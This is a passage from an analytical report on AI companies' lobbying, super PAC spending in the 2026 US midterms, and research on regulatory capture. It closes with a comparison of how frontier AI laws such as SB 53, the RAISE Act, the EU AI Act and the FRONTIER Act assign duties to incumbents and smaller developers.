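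Many other organisations lobby on AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found 1,024 organisations whose filings mentioned artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 304 in 2022. These organisations employed 3,570 lobbyists, a quarter of those registered in Washington. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 82 percent of the hiring. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

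A search like this counts a company that mentions AI once among 20 other topics, and misses one that lobbies for data centres under "energy infrastructure". Intuit, which ranked fourth, makes tax and accounting software and has little at stake in rules for frontier models.

Estimates of the money spent on AI lobbying are even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) used an analysis from the same organisation and reported $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, more than the record reported for the fourth quarter,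 so the two articles' figures can't measure the same thing.

### What a filing contains and leaves out

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 shows how little a company has to disclose. It gives a total of $890,000, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and the names of four lobbyists. It lists the House, the Senate, the White House and two government departments as places they contacted. It names no bills, and its longest description of what they discussed is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

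Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the following quarter is more informative. It names several bills, including one on chip exports and the annual defence bill, and lists seven lobbyists. Three of them had worked in government, and one had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. But like OpenAI's filing, it leaves out three things that the form has no box for: whether the company supported or opposed anything, how much it spent on each topic, and which legislators its lobbyists met.

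Large companies are even harder to assess, because AI is only part of their business. The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, describes a 2024 filing that covers $60,000 Microsoft paid to an outside firm. The firm's three lobbyists worked on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, online speech, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and patents. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of the $60,000 went to AI. Meta's lobbyists also spend much of their time on children's safety online. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists digital taxes and content moderation among the topics that all the biggest technology companies lobby on. Searching for "safety" doesn't isolate the AI lobbying, since the word may refer to a teenager's Instagram account or to a model that helps build weapons.

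The law also exempts several ways that companies advise officials by invitation. Testimony to a committee, service on a federal advisory committee, and written answers to an official's request for specific information don't count as lobbying. The last exemption would cover a developer's written reply to committee staff who asked how to define a frontier model. Federal filings also leave out lobbying at the state level, where legislators have passed most of America's AI rules.

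Organisations in the European Union's transparency register each report one annual figure, usually a range, for their spending on lobbying EU institutions. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, added up the entries and put the digital industry's spending at €151 million a year, with Meta the largest spender at €10 million. As in the United States, these figures cover lobbying on privacy, advertising and competition law as well as AI. The EU is more open about meetings. The European Commission publishes the dates of its senior staff's meetings with lobbyists, along with the organisations' names and a short subject line, so researchers can at least check who met officials while a rule was being developed.

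### The 2026 midterm elections

A super PAC is a U.S. political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of state laws. OpenAI itself is not the donor, although critics often treat the group as the company's own.

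Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta funded its own super PACs for state elections.

Sledge (2026) analysed the campaign finance records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for a House seat in New York City. As a state legislator, Bores had written a bill that imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

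To the extent that the two sides' advertisements cancelled each other out, the spending was the kind of waste Tullock described. The primary result doesn't prove that the money defeated Bores, because Lasher was a strong candidate backed by the retiring congressman, and Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, where it had spent $7.4 million by 26 October and still had $34 million in the bank. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it harder to see who finally received the money. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

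The AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats. This suggests a backlash against the industry, but doesn't show how much its advertisements contributed.

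The most widely quoted figures combine AI with cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a result by 4 November. The side the two industries backed had lost nine of them, at a cost of $74.7 million, against $28.3 million spent on the winning side. A later count, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. Crypto groups alone put $58.6 million into three losing candidates, so the combined result mostly reflects crypto spending.

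White also shows why a super PAC's self-reported success rate means little. The crypto network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future is modelled, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates.

These groups may still influence legislators who never face them in an election. White thinks much of their leverage comes from fear. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and no record would connect that decision with the $21.3 million. The 2026 defeats have presumably reduced that fear, but Leading the Future's unspent $34 million could pay for another campaign as large as the one over Bores.

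### Whether the incumbents want the same rules

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of the money may be on that side, but Anthropic's $20 million is a large exception.

Lobbying filings don't record whether a company supports or opposes a rule, so they don't show how often companies support binding ones. Companies' public positions show that alliances change with the issue. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI rules, while Anthropic backed some of them. Anthropic supports tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has fought them. Anthropic and Nvidia both report lobbying on "export controls", so a count of filings would make them look like allies. OpenAI and Anthropic differ on state rules but share some goals, and both belong to the Data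 Center Coalition, along with many of the largest technology companies. The coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund a campaign against Bores, whose bill left small developers alone but would have made it more expensive for a challenger to catch up with the leading companies. This is some evidence against the theory that those companies jointly want rules to keep competitors out, which would have given him reason to welcome the bill. His funding of the campaign fits a company that is trying to avoid a burden or would prefer a weaker federal law.

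Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because it fits both a sincere fear of an AI race and a wish to raise rivals' costs. The $20 million does make it less likely that Anthropic wanted weak rules just for the appearance of regulation, since it could have gotten that for less money.

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying in the first half of 2026 was probably defensive, as one would expect if officials can threaten companies with harm. Early in the year Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military uses it would allow, and its lobbying filing for that quarter lists defence procurement, "Supply Chain Risk" and "Acceptable Use Policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take models offline, and the company reported its highest lobbying spending yet for that quarter. OpenAI also spent a record amount that quarter, while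 the government was delaying its latest model. But both companies were also growing very fast, and would probably have hired more lobbyists even without these conflicts.

### Whether challengers spend too

In Tullock's model, a weaker contestant may spend very little because its spending has little effect. The records only partly support this. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko, and many were small start-ups. Some may have cared mainly about copyright or data centres, but they evidently thought lobbying was worth paying for.

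Challengers also have rich allies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many AI start-ups and argues against regulating open models. Its filings cover export controls, copyright and safety. Meta, the largest spender, has released models that anyone can download. When Leading the Future campaigns against a state law, it may therefore be helping small developers as well as OpenAI.

Lobbying by investors only partly represents challengers' interests. Andreessen Horowitz also owns part of OpenAI, so it has less reason than a start-up to object to a rule that favours OpenAI over that start-up. University groups and volunteers who publish open models usually have no investor. If a clause hurt only them, the big spenders might not notice it, or might accept it in exchange for something they wanted more.

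### How the spending compares with the stakes

All of this lobbying spending is tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Meta's $26.3 million was about 0.013 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $201 billion. OpenAI spent 0.02 percent of its approximately $13 billion in revenue that year on federal lobbying.

Revenue, however, is a poor measure of what a company can gain from a rule. Nvidia allows a better comparison because the value of a single government decision to the company can be roughly estimated. It raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, when American export controls were blocking an estimated $50 billion of sales to China. If a fifth of those sales would have been profit, an invented figure for illustration, lifting the controls would be worth $10 billion. The year's lobbying would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of that outcome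 by 0.05 percentage points.

Nvidia got much of what it wanted. The Trump administration approved sales of its AI chips to China, and Congress dropped limits on such sales from the defence bill for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. But President Trump announced in December 2025 that, in return, the government would take 25 percent of the revenue from the approved sales. On $10 billion of sales, that would be $2.5 billion, about 500 times Nvidia's lobbying spending. Lobbying records don't include such payments. In Tullock's terms, they are also less wasteful than lobbying, because the money goes to the Treasury, which can spend it on something useful.

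The gap between spending and stakes, known as the Tullock paradox, therefore doesn't show that AI companies buy influence cheaply. They may be getting little for their money, as the midterms suggest, or they may be free-riding, since Google and Microsoft also avoid any law that Leading the Future defeats. And if a developer persuaded officials in a single meeting to raise a coverage threshold, the change might save it hundreds of millions of dollars, but the meeting would hardly show up in the records compared with the $21.3 million that two super PAC networks spent on Alex Bores.

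## What interviews and public comments reveal about the channels of influence

Lobbying records don't show what companies say to officials. Some of it can be learned from people who work on AI policy and from the comments companies submit when a government asks for them. In early 2024, experts thought AI companies influenced American policy mainly by steering which problems and solutions officials discussed. Most feared this would lead to weak rules, and few mentioned rules that keep competitors out. Research on older regulations shows that business comments can change them, but the evidence on AI doesn't show this. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because a regulator who adopts a company's suggestion may be captured or just well informed.

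### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews that Wei held in January and February 2024. One interviewee worked for Congress and another used to. Five were academics or researchers, six came from American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four came from think tanks in the European Union and Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so they described the companies' conduct as outsiders.

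Wei first asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were involved and what they wanted. He then showed the interviewees a table of ways in which industries influence governments, and asked which mattered most for AI and whether any were missing. Two members of the team drew up a list of codes for the answers. The other two independently applied the codes to the anonymised transcripts, and the first two settled the few disagreements. These are the channels that interviewees named most often, with donations for comparison:

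| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Using money, jobs and computing power to shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
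| Media capture | Sponsoring content and events, and cultivating journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

The numbers show in how many interviews a channel came up as important, not how much influence passes through it. The table that Wei showed interviewees probably also prompted some of their answers. The channels overlap too. For example, a lobbyist who tells a senator that regulation will give China the lead is both advocating and setting the agenda.

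Interviewees had often heard the argument about China. They also said companies set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which officials treat as a starting point for regulation, and by moving the discussion to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, where the side that produces the numbers has the advantage.

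These forms of influence need not cost much, which may be one reason spending looks small beside the stakes. They resemble the earlier contest in which the incumbent's money counted four times as much because the incumbent was in the room. An executive at a European think tank thought the stage before a proposal exists was potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. Companies seem to have plenty of access at that stage. One interviewee noted that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

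Academic capture can happen without companies paying anyone to change their mind. The former staffer said that companies can support people who sincerely agree with them. Other interviewees gave examples of this support, such as funding a professorship or offering a seat on an advisory board. But a scholar with industry funding can publish more and meet more officials than an equally sincere scholar without it, so the money may affect what officials hear.

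### Weak rules or barriers to entry

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, higher computing thresholds, and laws that place duties on the businesses that use a model rather than on its developer. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. An executive at an American think tank said that AI developers weren't yet trying to protect themselves from competitors because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

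The former congressional staffer described how large companies can raise rivals' costs by having the law require what the large companies already do. Karpf made the same charge against Anthropic's proposals two years later.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but opinions diverged on the other goals, which ranged from innovation to community empowerment. People who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about which policies count as capture.

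Some of these views are now out of date. The think-tank executive's reason for doubting that companies wanted moats no longer holds, since OpenAI alone now has billions of dollars in revenue. One interviewee expected donations to become more important, and they have, through the super PACs of 2026. The economist's point still applies to companies that want to train a frontier model, but not to the many smaller developers that build on models they can download. The interviewees said little about enforcement, probably because the United States, Britain and the European Union weren't yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

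Birhane and colleagues looked for similar channels in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common kind was influence over public debate and knowledge, which fits the interviewees' emphasis on agenda-setting. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They selected 25 articles because the articles were about capture and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage of AI policy. Lobbying came up in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The categories are also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article, and they initially picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none of the same ones for 35, before agreeing on a final list. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining about unfair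 rules, can occur without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, and their list is most useful as a guide to what researchers should look for.

### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, a federal computing research programme, published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the rest. After discarding 485 as off-topic or too vague, they counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group includes private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

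The large companies mostly asked for less regulation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firms that invest in start-ups wanted federal law to preempt state laws. This fits poorly with the theory that the leading developers want rules to keep challengers out, since preemption may help the challengers just as much.

Beyond that, companies tended to want what suited their business. Meta, which gives away models for anyone to download, called such models the foundation of American leadership and opposed export controls on them. IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, wanted a clear division between developers' duties and those of the businesses that use their models. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, opposed making developers pay for downstream harm, because start-ups can't afford large compliance budgets.

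Anthropic was the main exception among the large developers. It wanted the government to require safety tests if there was evidence that models threatened national security. It also recommended export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These restrictions would hurt Meta more than Anthropic, because Meta publishes model weights and Anthropic doesn't. But a company that sincerely feared that a hostile government would misuse a powerful model would ask for the same thing, so the comment alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was motivated by security or by competition.

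The civil society groups whose responses Carvão and colleagues read closely had different concerns. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for instance, wanted regular audits for bias, while companies rarely mentioned discrimination. Hundreds of other responses in the group expressed strong opposition to AI, often because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission.

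*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the responses with those in the finished plan. The plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and AI development. Individuals wrote more about how AI affects people's lives, which the plan reflected less.

The White House had announced the plan's direction before anyone commented, which makes it hard to conclude that the companies wrote it. According to NITRD, the plan was meant to enhance America's "AI dominance" and keep unnecessary burdens off private companies. Companies that asked for this were asking for something the president had already promised. They might have influenced him earlier, or they might have agreed with him already. To find out whether the comments changed the plan, researchers would need a draft written before the comments arrived.

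The same problem arises when the result pleases the public. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied a 2024 consultation in which a US agency asked about the risks and benefits of open models, which anyone can download. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments and firms sent 30. Many of the individuals were anonymous, and the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. That July the agency advised against restricting open models for the time being, which both the anonymous commenters and Meta wanted.

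Aaronson and Moreno also examined consultations in Australia and Colombia, and found little sign in any of the three countries that officials had responded to what people told them. Besides inviting written comments, Australia held roundtables and an online town hall for more than 500 participants. It didn't publish who took part, so nobody outside the government can compare what companies wrote with what they said at these events.

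### Who supplies evidence

Companies know more about their models than officials do, and some scholars fear that companies can use this knowledge to overwhelm a regulator with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in public comments.

Tran and colleagues found 40 dockets about AI from ten federal agencies. A docket is the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The 40 dockets had received 13,698 comments. They removed duplicates, supplementary material, and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals.

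The researchers then used a language model to extract the sources that the comments cited. In 101 comments they had labelled by hand, the model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on their form, and at least 80 percent of its extractions were correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared comments of equal length.

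A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses, which gives little support to the idea that businesses were trying to overwhelm officials with studies.

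Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may be leaving detailed legal argument to the associations. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, but 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 55 percent of it. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it was in preprints, compared with 39 percent for universities. An official who relies on a company's own studies will therefore often rely on work that has not passed peer review.

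These results are good evidence against one version of the theory, but citations are a narrow measure of information. A frontier developer's most valuable knowledge is about its own models, and the developer can share it without citing anything, for example by telling an agency how long a safety test took. The business category also covers companies of every size and type, so the study can't show whether frontier developers supply more evidence than start-ups. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether regulators used any of the evidence, because many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation.

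### Whether regulators act on comments

Research on other US regulations has gone further by testing whether comments influenced the final rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

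Companies can also lobby after the comment period, while the White House is reviewing a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that a rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied on it. According to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), the researchers measured the changes by comparing the agency's draft with the final rule, using the kind of software that detects plagiarism. They found no similarly strong effect when only public interest groups had lobbied, but there were just a handful of such cases, too few to show much about how persuasive those groups would be if they lobbied more often.

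An agency can also discuss a comment at length without changing the rule in response. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies answer comments partly to protect a rule from a later lawsuit. Counting how often officials mention a company would therefore exaggerate its influence.

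Comparing the proposed rule with the final one can instead understate companies' influence. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes research on how companies can intimidate agencies. An agency that expects a fight may propose a weak rule from the start, so the text hardly changes even though the companies got what they wanted.

*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, suggests that groups may decide whether to campaign based on how likely they think they are to win. If AI companies do the same, some of their apparent success comes from campaigning on rules that would have changed anyway.

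It isn't clear how far any of this applies to AI. State legislatures have written most of America's AI rules, and unlike federal agencies, they don't have to publish proposals, collect comments and answer them. A company's suggestion to a legislator may therefore be harder to trace.

### Telling persuasion from capture

Suppose an agency proposes that developers complete a safety test within 30 days. A leading developer says the test takes 90 days, and the agency changes the deadline to 90. The edit looks the same whether the agency fixed an unworkable deadline or gave the developer two months it didn't need.

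The developer could be honest and still give an incomplete account. It might report only the facts that favour a longer deadline. It might also have no wish to mislead anyone, but know only about its own tests and not about a competitor's faster method.

According to *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the two define strong capture as regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove this, a researcher has to know what the public interest required and show that the industry caused the rules to depart from it. Most accusations of capture in AI policy establish no more than that a company asked for something and got it.

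One better way to check for capture is to judge the requests separately from the companies that made them. Suppose independent experts review 100 requests from leading developers without knowing who made each one, and consider 50 of them sound. One agency accepts 40 of the sound requests and 5 of the others. A second agency accepts 40 of the sound requests and 35 of the others. Both agencies listen to the industry, but only the second looks captured, because it also accepts most of the requests that the experts didn't consider sound.

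The experts could then examine requests from start-ups. If the first agency accepted only 10 of 50 equally sound requests from start-ups, the leading developers would have an advantage, even though nearly every request the agency accepted improved the rule. Even a well-informed agency can hear mostly about the problems of the companies it invites. The main weakness of this design is the difficulty of finding experts who understand frontier models and don't depend on the industry for money or computing power.

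An experiment could measure how much a comment's source affects whether officials find it convincing. Researchers would show officials the same technical comment, randomly attributed to a frontier developer, a start-up or a university. Officials might sensibly find it more convincing from the developer, which may know more, so the experiment should include false claims as well as true ones. Officials who deferred to status would accept more of the false claims when these were attributed to the developer.

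Researchers can also compare organisations that make equally good arguments. Kenny, Libgober and colleagues (2024) collected more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. They measured the commenters' wealth, the sophistication of their lobbying and their success. If rich organisations still win more often than poor ones whose comments are just as sophisticated, the quality of their comments can't fully explain their success.

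In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Congressional attention doesn't change whether a comment is accurate, so this suggests that some of the groups' influence didn't come from good information. However, agencies may also have had less freedom to accept good suggestions once Congress had made its wishes known.

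It also helps to see who else supports a request. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. When start-ups and a leading developer want the same definition, it probably doesn't favour the developer over the start-ups. Support from a safety group is less reassuring, because a group can support a rule on principle even when the rule also benefits the developer, as Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales that benefited bootleggers.

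The best evidence would come from giving companies access at random. If 40 qualified organisations applied for 20 places in a drafting group, an agency could draw lots. Researchers could then check whether the winners' requests ended up in the rule more often than the losers', much as Akcigit and colleagues did with close elections. This would measure how much a place in the group affects the rule. To learn whether the agency had gained good advice or granted favours, researchers would have to check the advice a year or two later, for example by finding out whether tests that supposedly took 90 days really did.

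## What the texts of AI rules show about who bears the burden

American laws on frontier AI put most of their duties on the companies that already lead the market. Most start-ups have no duties under them. The changes that companies won while states were drafting these laws helped small developers at least as much as large ones. The rules differ most in how they treat challengers that have raised enough money to train a frontier model but don't yet have much revenue.

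### Thresholds and duties

Most of the rules set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The threshold is usually 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Some rules add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. The table covers two California bills, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act, the federal FRONTIER Act and the proposal that Amodei published for Anthropic in June 2026.

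| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100m to train | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care to prevent critical harm, yearly outside audit |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500m in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk assessments, report incidents |
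| RAISE Act (New York, amended version, from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500m in revenue | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports and a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, regardless of revenue | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations; a middle tier above $50m in revenue with $1bn in AI spending; a top tier above $5bn with $10bn | Reports from all; framework and yearly audit from the middle tier; licensed verifier for the top tier |
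| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either $500m in AI revenue or $1bn in AI research spending | Tests, risk reports, independent evaluation, security; government power to block a model |

The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, while SB 53 uses revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU also places lighter duties on providers of smaller general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

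None of these rules requires a developer to get a licence before it releases a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer in the middle or top tier must file a statement about its owners and pay a fee, but officials don't decide whether it can enter the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, could refuse to let a new airline fly.

The differences between the rules matter most to companies in the middle. Here is how they would treat four invented companies whose yearly figures have stayed the same for three years:

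| Company | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent: $65bn revenue, $30bn AI spending, model above 10²⁶ | All duties | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| Challenger: $300m revenue, $2bn AI spending, model above 10²⁶ | Basic duties | All duties | Middle tier | All duties |
| Laboratory without products: no revenue, $1.5bn AI spending, model above 10²⁶ | Basic duties | All duties | Basic duties | All duties |
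| Small developer: $50m revenue, $200m AI spending, model of 3 × 10²⁵ | None | All duties | None | None |

The EU's rules are the hardest on the small developer, which has the same formal duties as the incumbent unless it can persuade the European Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Anthropic's proposal exempts the small developer but treats the laboratory without products like an incumbent. SB 53 doesn't treat that laboratory like an incumbent, because it ignores spending.

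A developer's lack of sales doesn't make its model safer, so someone who sincerely feared dangerous models would want the rules to cover the laboratory. An incumbent that wanted to burden its best-funded challengers would want the same thing. The clause is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it does limit Amodei's claim that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors, because the proposals favour only those that are well behind the frontier.

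### Which duties reach a small developer in California

Amodei has cited the thresholds in California's bills as evidence that Anthropic looks after small developers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it praised the bill's "exemptions for startups and smaller companies".

The statute only partly supports this. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a company that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations owes nothing. A company that has trained one, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" even if its revenue is zero. It then has four kinds of duty:

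- It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.
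- It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers, and it must tell them about their rights.

A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments for the public, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must provide an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

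The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to these large developers. Smaller developers are not wholly exempt, because California's attorney general might still pursue them under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees. But most companies would put the basic report on their website anyway, so Amodei is close to right about the cost.

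The legislature wrote in the statute's findings that it aimed not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also warned that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### What compliance might cost

Suppose complying with all the duties costs $5 million a year, enough to pay ten people $400,000 each and spend $1 million on outside auditing. That is about 0.008 percent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, 1 percent for one with $500 million, and 10 percent for one with $50 million. If every developer had the same duties, the burden relative to revenue would be 1,300 times as heavy for the smallest of these companies as for the largest.

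SB 53 removes most of this difference. If the basic duties cost a small frontier developer $50,000 a year (also an invented figure), a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue on them. The heaviest relative burden would then fall on a company with revenue just above $500 million, as it does on middle-sized firms in the American wage data.

These assumptions are hard to replace with real figures. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes an estimate of developers' costs. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so its estimates cover other kinds of AI.

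Revenue can also be a misleading measure of the burden on a start-up. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier begins at $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. A duty that costs $5 million a year would take 30 percent of that. But a company in this tier has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same three years, so the duty would add at most 1.5 percent to its average yearly spending. Investors who can provide $1 billion are unlikely to give up over the extra cost.

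A law affects competition through the cost it adds to what a company already does. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". For these companies, the added cost may be close to zero. According to the statute's findings, the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but some developers' reporting is inconsistent or insufficient. SB 53 therefore probably gives the more careful large developers a small advantage over the less careful ones. This is a mild form of raising rivals' costs, and it is also what one would want a safety law to do.

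The Information reports in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic disagrees with other big technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The proposal would place the same formal duty on all of them, so their disagreement suggests that they expect different costs or care differently about safety.

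Fixed fines create the same imbalance as fixed costs. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, counts each day as a separate violation, and applies them to frontier developers of every size. Fifty days at the maximum would cost a developer with $50 million in annual revenue that entire amount, but would cost the incumbent with $65 billion in revenue less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this by tying penalties to worldwide revenue.

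### Crossing a threshold

A threshold creates a jump in costs for a company that crosses it. If SB 53's extra duties cost $5 million, a frontier developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million earns $2 million more but spends $5 million more on compliance. Some French firms avoid a similar jump by staying just below 50 employees.

Few AI developers are likely to hold back their revenue for this reason. A company whose revenue doubles every year goes from $250 million to $1 billion in two years, and turning customers away would lose it far more money than a compliance team would cost. Splitting itself up wouldn't help either, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. A small laboratory controlled by a large company therefore also counts as large.

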